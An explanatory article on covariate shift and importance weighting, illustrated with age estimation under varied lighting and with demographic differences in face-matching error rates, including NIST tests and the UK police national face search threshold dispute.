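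One simulation fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve, with the training inputs centred on 1 and the deployment inputs on 2. Cross-validation was used to choose how strongly to apply the weights. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Choosing with knowledge of the test answers would have given 0.069.

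Weighted scores have not always been so reliable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) cites experiments by Kouw and Loog in which various weighted estimates consistently understated the expected error. A developer who relied on such a score would overestimate how well the system would perform in deployment.

### Adding conditions and adding weights

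Ueki and colleagues compared three ways of training the estimator. Their results under side light, as average losses on the scale defined above, were:

| Training | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Standard light only | 2.83 | 6.51 |
| All 17 conditions | 2.64 | 4.40 |
| All 17 conditions, with importance weights | 2.54 | 3.90 |

Adding the missing conditions produced most of the gain. It accounted for 2.11 of the total drop of 2.61 for women (81%) and 0.19 of 0.29 for men (about two thirds). The weights reduced the remaining loss by 11% for women and 4% for men.

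Even the best results had large errors. The typical error, calculated as the square root of the loss, was about 1.6 times the spread of human guesses for men and 2.0 times for women. At an age where people's guesses spread by 6 years, that is roughly 10 and 12 years. Ueki and colleagues suggest that women's ages were harder to estimate because hairstyles and make-up varied more.

The team gave no margins of error. There were only 250 men, and five images of the same man are far from independent, so the drop from 2.64 to 2.54 could be due to chance. The three training sets may also have differed in size. If the set with all 17 conditions was much larger, some of its advantage would have come from having more images rather than more varied lighting.

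An estimator trained on the side-lit images alone would also have been a useful comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether the weights did more than pick out the matching condition. Suppose the 17 conditions were equally common in training and each image's condition could always be identified from its features. Since every test image was side-lit, the correct weight would be 17 for side-lit images and 0 for all others, so weighting would discard sixteen seventeenths of the data. Images from the other conditions should get some weight only to the extent that their features resemble those of side-lit faces.

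### The price of large weights

Weighting removes the bias from the average but makes it less precise, because a few examples now count for most of it. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example with 10% side-lit images, 1,000 training images include 100 with a weight of 8 and 900 with a weight of 0.22. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 6,444, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 6,444, or about 155. If losses vary equally within both groups, the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average over 155 labelled images from the place of use. The figure falls quickly as side-lit images become rarer in training:

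| Side-lit share in training | Weight of a side-lit image | Weight of any other image | What 1,000 images are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.25 | 308 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.22 | 155 |
| 5% | 16 | 0.21 | 78 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.20 | 16 |
| 0% | undefined | 0.20 | – |

In the last row, the weight of a side-lit image would be 0.8 divided by zero. The other images represent only 20% of what the camera will capture, and reweighting them cannot make up for the missing 80%. Importance weighting therefore requires overlap, meaning that any input that can occur in deployment must have some chance of occurring in training. KLIEP assumes overlap and gives no warning when it is absent. It scales the weights of the available images to an average of 1, so the output can look normal even if every relevant image is missing.

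Ueki and colleagues acknowledge that their test lighting was also one of the training conditions. They consider this practical, and it may be for a developer who can reproduce the customer's lighting in a studio. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that weighting would help in a shop whose light resembles none of the 17 conditions. They leave that case to future work and point to a theoretical study of weighting as a starting point.

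*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that, for errors that count as 0 or 1, the largest weight multiplies the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 unweighted examples, the measured error has a 95% chance of being no more than 3.9 percentage points too low. With a largest weight of 8, that margin grows to 31 points. The paper's sharper bound depends mainly on the average squared weight, which equals the actual sample size divided by the effective one. In the example, the average squared weight is 6.4 and the margin is about 21 points.

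Weighting can fail even when every deployment input could appear in training. Cortes and colleagues simulated training and deployment data as bell-shaped clusters of points. When the training clusters were 0.3 times as wide as the deployment clusters, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. Points far from the centre were rare in training, so the few that appeared received enormous weights and dominated the fit. Learning succeeded when the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide. For bell-shaped distributions, the average squared weight is finite only if the training spread is more than about 0.71 times the deployment spread, a limit that lies between the two simulated ratios.

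One remedy, also from Shimodaira, is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights of 8 and 0.22 become 2.83 and 0.47. The effective sample size rises from 155 to 500, but side-lit images now carry 40% of the total weight, half of what they should. Developers usually pick a single power, for example by weighted cross-validation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) proposes averaging models fitted with different powers, since the data may not clearly favour one power.

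Another remedy is to leave irrelevant differences out of the weights. Suppose a tenth of the studio images have a red backdrop and the shop has red walls. The correct weights are then 10 for images with the red backdrop and 0 for all others, and 1,000 images are worth 100, although the backdrop has nothing to do with anyone's age. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first train a network to reduce each input to a few features that predict the label, and then estimate the weights from those features. Under their assumptions, the part of the error bound that comes from estimating the weights shrinks roughly as

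n^(−β / (2β + k)),

where n is the number of examples, k the number of features and β a measure of how smoothly the weights vary. With β = 2, halving this term takes about 23 times as much data for 5 features and more than a quadrillion times as much for 100. These are worst-case bounds, and real data may be far kinder. On six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants that the team compared.

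Reducing an image to a few features has its own risk, which Jiao and colleagues include in their general bound. If the features don't distinguish a shadow from a wrinkle, a 40-year-old in side light and a 50-year-old in even light may have the same features. The shift is then partly a concept shift, which importance weights cannot correct. Ueki and colleagues' 100 features could have had this problem.

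### When weights change the model

Correctly weighting the training images to match deployment may make no difference to the fitted model. For example, an age estimator might guess correctly in ordinary light but 5 years too high in side light. If a developer can only subtract one fixed number c from all its guesses, the squared error is smallest when c is 5 times the share of side-lit images. If that share is 10% in training and 80% in deployment, unweighted training gives c = 0.5 and a mean squared error of 16.25 in deployment, while weighted training gives c = 4 and a mean squared error of 4. But if the estimator can detect side light and correct for it separately, it will learn to subtract 5 years in side light and nothing otherwise, whatever the weights.

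The estimator with a single correction is misspecified, meaning that no value of c makes it right everywhere. Shimodaira showed that weighting matters in the long run only for misspecified models. A correctly specified model has one setting that is best for every input, and Tian (2024) points out in *Lecture 3* that this setting is also best for any mixture of inputs. Weighting can therefore only make such a model's fit noisier.

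In their paper on KLIEP, Sugiyama and colleagues argued against simply using a model flexible enough to fit anything, because very flexible models vary too much from one small training set to the next. Developers therefore have to choose a moderate level of flexibility, and they need weighted cross-validation to choose it well. This argument is weaker now because deep networks often work well even when they are flexible enough to fit every training example.

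Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained such networks to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with relative weights for the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. At first the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the training data the effect had largely disappeared. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, about the same as for networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it no longer has to get some images wrong to get others right, so the weights have little effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained mathematically why the effect fades.

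These experiments weighted examples by class, as for label shift, so they are only indirect evidence about lighting. The networks also trained for far longer than many do in practice. Developers usually adapt the language model BERT to a new task in three or four passes through the training data, but in Byrd and Lipton's tests the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore still affect predictions when training stops early. A penalty on large coefficients, like the one in Ueki and colleagues' estimator, also preserved some of the weights' effect, but how much depended on the penalty's strength, which developers normally set for other reasons.

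Kimura and Hino cite a 2023 theoretical result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that weighting can be necessary even for very flexible models if they are misspecified. However, Jiao and colleagues cite theoretical work from the same year that identifies conditions under which unweighted learning is as fast as any method can be.

Byrd and Lipton did find a lasting effect when they removed some of the training examples of one class. The networks then assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not undo this. Byrd and Lipton suggest discarding examples as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large. In the earlier example, a developer who wanted 80% of the images to be side-lit would keep all 100 side-lit images and only 25 of the other 900.

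## Face matchers tested on populations from other regions

An airport can photograph every traveller under the same lighting, but many may come from countries with few faces in the matcher's training data. In tests, false match rates have differed between regions by a factor of 100, even on good photographs. Researchers largely agree that these differences exist, but not on what causes them.

### One threshold for everyone

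A one-to-one matcher locates the face in each of two photographs, and its neural network turns each face into a list of numbers called a feature vector, with 512 entries in many research systems. The matcher then computes a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and compares it with the threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for NIST, that the network extracts identity information from photographs of people it has usually never seen, so it has no list of people to choose from.

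To set the threshold, developers run the matcher on many pairs of strangers and pick a score that only a small share of the pairs reach, such as 1 in 30,000. In another population, that share can be very different. Suppose the scores of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Average score of two strangers | False match rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 in 31,600 |
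| 0.15 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 0.20 | 1 in 740 |

False matches are about 43 times as common in the last row as in the first, even though almost all strangers still score far below 0.5. The ratio depends on how strict the threshold is. At a threshold of 0.3, the same shift in mean score from 0.10 to 0.20 would raise the false match rate from 2.3% to 15.9%, a factor of only 7.

This is covariate shift, with a pair of photographs as the input. Whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on where the matcher is used, but some kinds of pair are more common in a new region. The threshold, like the rest of the model, is fitted to data, so the false match rate measured in the trial holds only for the distribution of pairs in that trial.

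That distribution depends on who the people are and how the testers pair them. A random pair might be an old man and a young woman, whom a matcher can easily tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race gave a false match rate roughly 100 times that of random pairing. O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011), in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, likewise found that measured accuracy changed substantially when they varied the race of the people in non-matching pairs.

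Most systems apply one threshold to everyone, since they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph. Academic studies often choose a separate threshold for each group instead, so that all groups have the same false match rate, and then compare missed matches. Grother and colleagues object that this hides the differences in false matches that a real system would produce.

### Western and East Asian algorithms in 2006

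People tend to recognise faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races. Psychologists call this the other-race effect and attribute it mainly to experience. Between three and nine months, infants get better at telling apart faces of their own race and worse at telling apart those of other races. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) tested whether algorithms show the same effect.

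Researchers took 13 algorithms from a US government competition held in 2006, eight from France, Germany and the United States and five from China, Japan and South Korea. They put the scores on a common scale and combined each group into a single algorithm, one "Western" and one "East Asian". The first experiment used pairs of photographs, one taken under controlled light and the other under uncontrolled light, such as in a corridor. There were about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of Caucasian faces, all of people aged 18 to 35. At the low false match rates that security applications need, the Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian algorithm on East Asian faces.

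Some of the non-matching pairs also differed in sex or age, so the team ran a second experiment with 40 same-sex pairs of young adults for each race. This time they measured accuracy across all possible thresholds. Both algorithms did better on the Caucasian faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western algorithm. The 26 students who judged the same pairs showed the usual other-race effect, and their accuracy varied less with the race of the faces than the algorithms' did.

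Phillips and colleagues had no access to the training data. They thought all the developers had probably used a public dataset that was 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian, and that the East Asian developers might have added more East Asian faces. This conjecture would fit the results of both experiments. The accuracy measures allow a different threshold for each population, so they don't show how well the algorithms work when an operator keeps the old threshold for a new population.

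### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

The 2019 study measured errors at fixed thresholds. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and border-crossing photographs. Only the mugshots included a record of race. For the other images, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

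Part of the study, described in an annex, shows what happens when a threshold set on one population is used on others. NIST set each algorithm's threshold on pairs of US mugshots so that the false match rate was 0.00003 (about 1 in 33,000). It then applied the same threshold to 195 billion comparisons between application photographs from around the world.

False match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. On the application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were also two to five times as high for women as for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

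Rates of missed matches usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, and which groups had the highest rates depended on the photographs. Black people had the lowest rate in the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others in the lower-quality border pictures. Grother and colleagues attribute the reversal to image quality, since police take mugshots with equipment designed to photograph people of all races well. They say the mugshot result could also reflect differences in the time between a person's two photographs.

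A number of algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on Caucasian faces. NIST reported in a 2022 slide presentation that some Chinese algorithms had higher false match rates in Europe. Some one-to-many search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and NIST noted in its press release that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

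### Two confusions about the evidence

The best-known study in the public debate, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested gender classification, not identity matching. Grother and colleagues complain that critics of face recognition widely cited two gender-classification studies that had not evaluated a matcher. The two kinds of error can occur separately. A classifier might label a woman as a man in every photograph, while a matcher correctly links all her photographs because their feature vectors are similar.

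Grother and colleagues found large differences between groups in false matches, but defenders of the technology have sometimes relied on missed matches, which are less revealing. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the American think tank ITIF, argued that NIST's data showed the best algorithms are "neither racist nor sexist". It cited 17 leading algorithms that missed at most 0.49% of matches for black women and 0.85% for white men. These figures are good evidence about missed matches, but they don't measure false matches.

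### False match rates since 2019

NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes the results on a page last updated in March 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, then compares high-quality portraits of strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups, and the page lists the ratio of the highest group false match rate to the lowest.

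NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, gives detailed figures for one algorithm from the company Innovatrics at this nominal rate. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country, they include:

| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
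| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

Sex and age are the same throughout, so neither can account for the 15-fold difference between Poland and Ghana. All five rates exceed the nominal 1 in 33,000, probably because two young men from one country look more alike than the average pair used to set the threshold.

Another chart, which includes women and other age groups, shows a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 (slightly higher than in the first chart), 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is about 220 times the first. It is the chance that the matcher would accept a Nigerian woman over 65 who presented the passport of another, chosen at random. Few travellers present someone else's passport, so at a passport gate the high rate mostly weakens security. In a search of a large database, the matcher compares each photo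 with those of thousands of strangers, any of which could falsely match.

NIST warns against generalising from one algorithm, such as Innovatrics's, to another. In its slides, NIST also estimates false match rates from one-to-many searches. The estimated rate for West African women was about 4 times the rate for Eastern European women with one search algorithm, and about 60 times with another. NIST reports that some developers have addressed the differences since 2019, but that leading algorithms, although very accurate, still generally have different error rates for different groups.

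### Training data, anatomy and image quality

Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, and NIST's publications differ in which ones they emphasise. In the 2019 press release, Grother called the results of the Asian algorithms "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes". The current results page states that false positives occur "primarily due to anatomic similarity of the faces", though it also mentions groups with too few images in the training data. The December 2025 slides attribute the disparities to developers' failure to use diverse data and to train their algorithms to equalise false positive rates.

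Image quality mainly affects missed matches. It is the weakest of the three explanations for the differences in false matches between populations, because those differences persist in well-lit frontal portraits.

Anatomy must play some part in false matches, since even good matchers have trouble separating identical twins. But several Chinese algorithms do not have a high false match rate on East Asian faces, so similarity among those faces cannot by itself explain the high rates of other algorithms. The similarity that a matcher measures also depends on which features its network has learned. A network trained on few East Asian faces may never learn the details that distinguish them, and would then give high scores to pairs of strangers that another network separates easily. The Chinese algorithms' results therefore fit the training-data explanation, although the developers may have differed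 in other ways too, and the results concern only East Asian faces.

A matcher can do badly on a group in two ways. The scores for strangers and the scores for two photographs of the same person may overlap more, in which case no threshold works well. Or both sets of scores may be higher without overlapping more, so that the group needs a higher threshold. Grother and colleagues cite tests by the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators in which four algorithms produced more false matches but fewer missed matches for African Americans than for Caucasians, as they would if all the scores were higher. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019), one matcher separated strangers from same-person pairs at least as well for African Americans as for Caucasians, although nobody had designed its training set to be balanced.

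### Experiments that change the training mix

Face matchers clearly do worse on groups left out of their training data. *Frequency Matters* (2025) compared a model trained on BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset with equal shares of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, with models trained on versions that had one group removed. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing group, and in most cases the differences between groups grew. Removing a group also made the dataset smaller, but that alone should have affected all the groups about equally.

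In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) varied the shares of four racial groups in the training data. Equal shares gave neither the highest average accuracy nor the smallest gaps in accuracy between groups. In some tests, models were more accurate on Asian faces after training on African or Caucasian images than after training on Asian ones.

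Gong, Liu and Jain (2020), in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, found that models trained on BUPT-Balancedface still did best on White faces. Training on White faces also improved accuracy for the other groups, perhaps because it taught the network patterns common to all faces. They also suggested that the images in the training and test sets might favour White people.

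Later results are less uniform. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) lists nine models trained on the balanced dataset. Six were most accurate on Caucasian faces and three on Asian faces, and their average accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 96.8%. Four models trained on large unbalanced datasets reached 97.6% to 98.9%, and their accuracy varied between groups by a similar amount or less. The models also differ in design, so the amount of data may not fully explain these results.

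All these accuracy figures come from a benchmark that picks the best threshold for each group separately. When Bultygov and colleagues instead gave each of the four large-data models a single threshold, at which it falsely matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of Caucasian strangers, the groups differed much more. Pairs of African strangers matched 6.7 to 8.8 times as often as Caucasian pairs, Asian pairs 4.8 to 7.7 times and Indian pairs 5.4 to 6.0 times. Even the most accurate model, whose accuracy with separate thresholds varied by less than one percentage point between groups, had ratios of 6.7, 4.8 and 5.4, the lowest for each group. The ratios would probably be larger at NIST's stricter threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift in them that multiplies the false match rate by 7 at 1 in 1,000 would multiply it by about 12 at 1 in 33,000.

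Giving each group its own threshold removes most of the problem in the best of the four large-data models, but not all of it. With each threshold set to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the model still missed 0.5% of matches for Caucasian faces, 1.1% for African faces, 1.5% for Indian faces and 2.0% for Asian faces.

Synthetic faces allow developers to balance a dataset without photographing more people. *SynthFaces* (2026) compares a model trained on 500,000 balanced synthetic images with one trained on another synthetic dataset, Vec2Face. It measures the ratio of the highest to the lowest rate of missed matches among racial groups, where 1 means parity. Averaged over five benchmarks, the ratio was 1.10 with the balanced data and 1.53 with Vec2Face. The paper reports this as a 40% reduction, but a drop from 1.53 to 1.10 is 28%. The balanced model had lower overall accuracy, and the comparison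 does not cover false matches, where the differences between groups are larger.

One possible reason for these mixed results is that "balanced" datasets are less balanced than their labels suggest. A dataset could contain equal numbers of Asian and African faces but draw most of the Asian ones from a single country. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that such categories are too coarse and proposes scoring each face on a continuous scale for each demographic attribute. Another possible reason is that minimising the average loss over a balanced dataset gives each group equal weight but doesn't require pairs of strangers to get equal scores across groups.

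### Correcting the scores after training

Bultygov and colleagues changed how the matcher compares feature vectors, without changing the networks that produce them. They had noticed that the vectors of non-Caucasian and female faces tended to lie closer to those of other people. A similarity of 0.4 is weaker evidence of a match where vectors lie closer together, because many strangers score almost as high.

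The method measures crowding by comparing each new face with a reference set of 54,000 people, divided equally by sex and among four racial groups. It finds the 128 nearest faces, calculates how tightly they cluster, and lowers the match score for faces in dense regions. It doesn't need information about the race of the person being matched. In the four large-data models, the false match rate for African faces fell from 6.7–8.8 times the Caucasian rate to 0.9–1.7 times, with almost no change in accuracy. Nearly all of the gain appeared when the reference set was balanced, so a balanced dataset may be more useful for calibrating scores than for training the network.

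The result depends strongly on the settings. With 10 neighbours instead of 128, the false match rate for African faces fell to 3% of the Caucasian rate, and with 1,024 it stayed at four to five times that rate. The team compared these settings on the same benchmark that supplied the main results, so the results may look better than they would elsewhere. On a second benchmark, one model made 5.2 times as many false matches for Asian faces as for Caucasian ones before the correction, and 2.4 times as many after it. The cause also remains in dispute, because faces could crowd together either through anatomy or through features that the network failed to learn.

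Operators who can't change the matcher can raise the threshold. NIST advises them to test the system on the people it will serve and to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. In the bell-curve example, the population whose strangers score 0.20 on average needs a threshold of 0.6 for a false match rate of 1 in 31,600. If two photographs of the same person in the first population score 0.8 on average, with the same spread, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the system miss 2.3% of that population's true matches, up from 0.13%.

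## The UK police face search and whom it falsely matches

British police chiefs raised the threshold of their national face search in 2024, after a test showed that it falsely matched some groups far more often than others. They reversed the change about a month later, when forces complained that they were losing leads. The test gives error rates by sex and ethnicity at five thresholds, so we can calculate how the average error changes with the mix of people the police search for.

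### The search and the test

The Police National Database combines records from forces across the United Kingdom. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), officers search it by submitting an image of an unknown person, usually from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. Cognitec's software compares the image with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. A trained operator inspects the possible matches and passes any likely one to an investigator, who must check it again and look for other evidence. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

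The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. They included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people. "Asian" here covers people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, so the results provide little evidence about the East Asian faces in the American tests. The reference database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group.

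In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. The right person came first in 3,510 of them:

| Type of probe photograph | Searches | Right person first |
|---|---|---|
| Custody-style | 283 | 283 |
| Taken by someone else with a phone | 1,135 | 1,133 |
| Taken with a digital camera | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Selfie | 1,015 | 1,014 |

The right person came second in two of the three exceptions, and the software could not process the face in the third. NPL's staff had marked the eye positions by hand in 28 photographs whose first result looked wrong. All the photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none came from CCTV. The near-perfect ranking therefore doesn't show how well the software handles blurred CCTV images.

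### False matches at five thresholds

Ranking alone can't reveal when the right person is absent, because someone always comes first. NPL therefore ran another 3,914 searches without the volunteer's own photograph in the database and counted how many returned a stranger above the threshold. That share is the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

| Person in the probe | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
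|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All volunteers | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| *True matches found (TPIR), all volunteers* | *99.8%* | *99.5%* | *99.0%* | *97.4%* | *91.9%* |

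At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

A false match puts the wrongly matched person in the database at risk, because the police may come to treat them as a suspect. Most people the search returns belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the high false-match rate for Black women mainly puts other Black women at risk.

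Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an article for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. That ratio is for a match threshold of 0.80, and it falls to 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70. The gap between the two groups' false positive rates shrinks as the threshold rises, from 57 percentage points at 0.70 to 10 at 0.80 and about 1 at 0.85. A stricter threshold increases the ratio but reduces the number of false matches in every group.

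The ratio of 100 is also imprecise. The 0.1% for White women corresponds to about one search in 800. The 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. If the roughly 590 searches had been independent, the standard error would have been only 1.2 points, but they involved just 60 women, and a woman who resembles someone in the database may do so in most of her photographs. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between Black women and Black men, or between White people and the other two groups.

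A higher threshold would remove most of the problem for Asian people. At 0.85, the software found 99.2% of their true matches with an FPIR of 0.2%, close to its performance for White people at 0.80 (98.7% and 0.04%). For Black women, the FPIR was still 1.2% at 0.85, and at 0.90, where it reached zero, the software found only 90.1% of their true matches. Their scores for strangers and for true matches evidently overlap more.

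### Reweighting the test by arrests

The overall rate of 2.7% comes from a group of volunteers recruited to include similar numbers of women and men and many people from ethnic minorities. Police searches have a different mix. NPL prints arrest numbers for 2021/22 as one hypothetical profile of the people in probe images. Weighting the group rates at 0.80 by those numbers gives:

| Person in the probe | Arrests | Share | FPIR | Share × FPIR |
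|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3,582 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 0.020% |
| Asian men | 38,384 | 7.2% | 5.3% | 0.383% |
| Black women | 5,371 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 0.100% |
| Black men | 45,536 | 8.6% | 0.4% | 0.034% |
| White women | 70,589 | 13.3% | 0.1% | 0.013% |
| White men | 367,019 | 69.2% | 0.0% | 0.000% |
| All | 530,481 | 100% | | about 0.55% |

This subpopulation shift cuts the average false-match rate to a fifth of its value in the test. Someone who saw only the 0.55% average would think the search far safer than the test suggested, but the rate for Black women would still be 9.9%. That is 18 times the new average, whereas it was less than 4 times the average in the test.

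Asian men would account for about 70% of the searches that return a false match, despite making up 7% of all searches. Black women, at 1% of searches, would account for 18%. The average false-match rate depends mostly on the rate for Asian men, which has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the average could plausibly be as low as 0.2% or as high as 0.9%.

NPL did its own reweighting at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of probes from the six groups, 34% of searches for an absent person returned someone, and with the arrest profile 13% did. (Multiplying the printed rates by the arrest shares gives about 14%.) The drop is smaller than at 0.80 because White people also produce many false matches at the lower threshold. NPL then calculated who the top-ranked strangers would be under the arrest profile:

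| | Share of probes | Share of top-ranked strangers, no threshold | Share of top-ranked strangers at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

With equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of the false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. NPL concludes that the mix of probes can affect the balance of candidates more than bias in the algorithm does. That is true of the totals, but the algorithm's differences still matter, because under the arrest profile Black women appear as false candidates about nine times as often as their share of searches would suggest.

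Reweighting the probes also leaves the test's reference database unchanged, with six groups of equal size. The real database is about 100 times as large and probably has a very different make-up. Suppose each group's share of its 19 million photographs matched its share of arrests, and every false match came from the same group as the probe. A probe of a Black woman would then be compared with about 190,000 photographs of Black women instead of 30,000, and a probe of a White woman with 2.5 million photographs of White women. If comparisons were independent, the FPIR at 0.80 would rise from 9.9% to about 49% for Black women and from 0.1% to about 8% for White women, and the ratio between them would fall from 100 to 6. These figures are rough, particularly the one for White women, but they show that error rates measured on a balanced database do not apply to an unbalanced one.

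NPL measured the software's errors without investigating their cause. Too few Black women or Asian men in Cognitec's training data could explain the errors, but the data are not public, so nobody outside the company can check. A general shortage of Black faces would not easily explain why Black men had an FPIR of 0.4%. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, wants police forces to test routinely for bias from any source. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) lists technology design, training data and watchlist composition as sources.

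### The reversed threshold

Wilding and Boffey base their account of the dispute on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policing across forces. Police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024, and the NPCC ordered a higher threshold. According to the documents, this greatly reduced the effect of the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the NPCC restored the old threshold the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later official inspection, dates both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

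In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lowers the share of true matches found by only 2.4 percentage points. If real searches behaved like the test, nearly all the potential matches that disappeared must have been of the wrong person, and about three quarters of the searches that used to return a candidate would have returned only wrong ones. The other possibility is that CCTV stills give true matches much lower scores than NPL's sharp photographs do, so the higher threshold removed many real leads. Biometric Update reports that both false positives and successful matches fell, but no published figures separate the two, so nobody outside the police can judge how much the lower threshold helped solve crimes or how many false candidates it added.

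The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that at this threshold the software returned the true match in over 99% of test searches. NPL found that it did so in 99.0% of searches at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the threshold in use is probably 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are substantial.

Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the NPCC's lead for the database, said the decision to revert "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm, DESIblitz reported. In response to NPL's report, the APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said police had evidently deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

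Outside scrutiny came late. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, and NPL delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Home Office published the report that December. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

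### Human review as a safeguard

The Home Office argues that having a trained operator and then an investigator review each match reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. It treats every match as intelligence rather than evidence, and the police reissued their training and guidance after the test. NPL's study excluded human review, so its rates measure how often the search shows the operator someone other than the person sought, which is much more common than a wrongful arrest. According to the NPCC's documents, by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the database.

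Human review is also difficult because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect, and the operator has to reject them. Neither NPL nor the Home Office has published how often operators succeed, or whether their success rate differs between groups.

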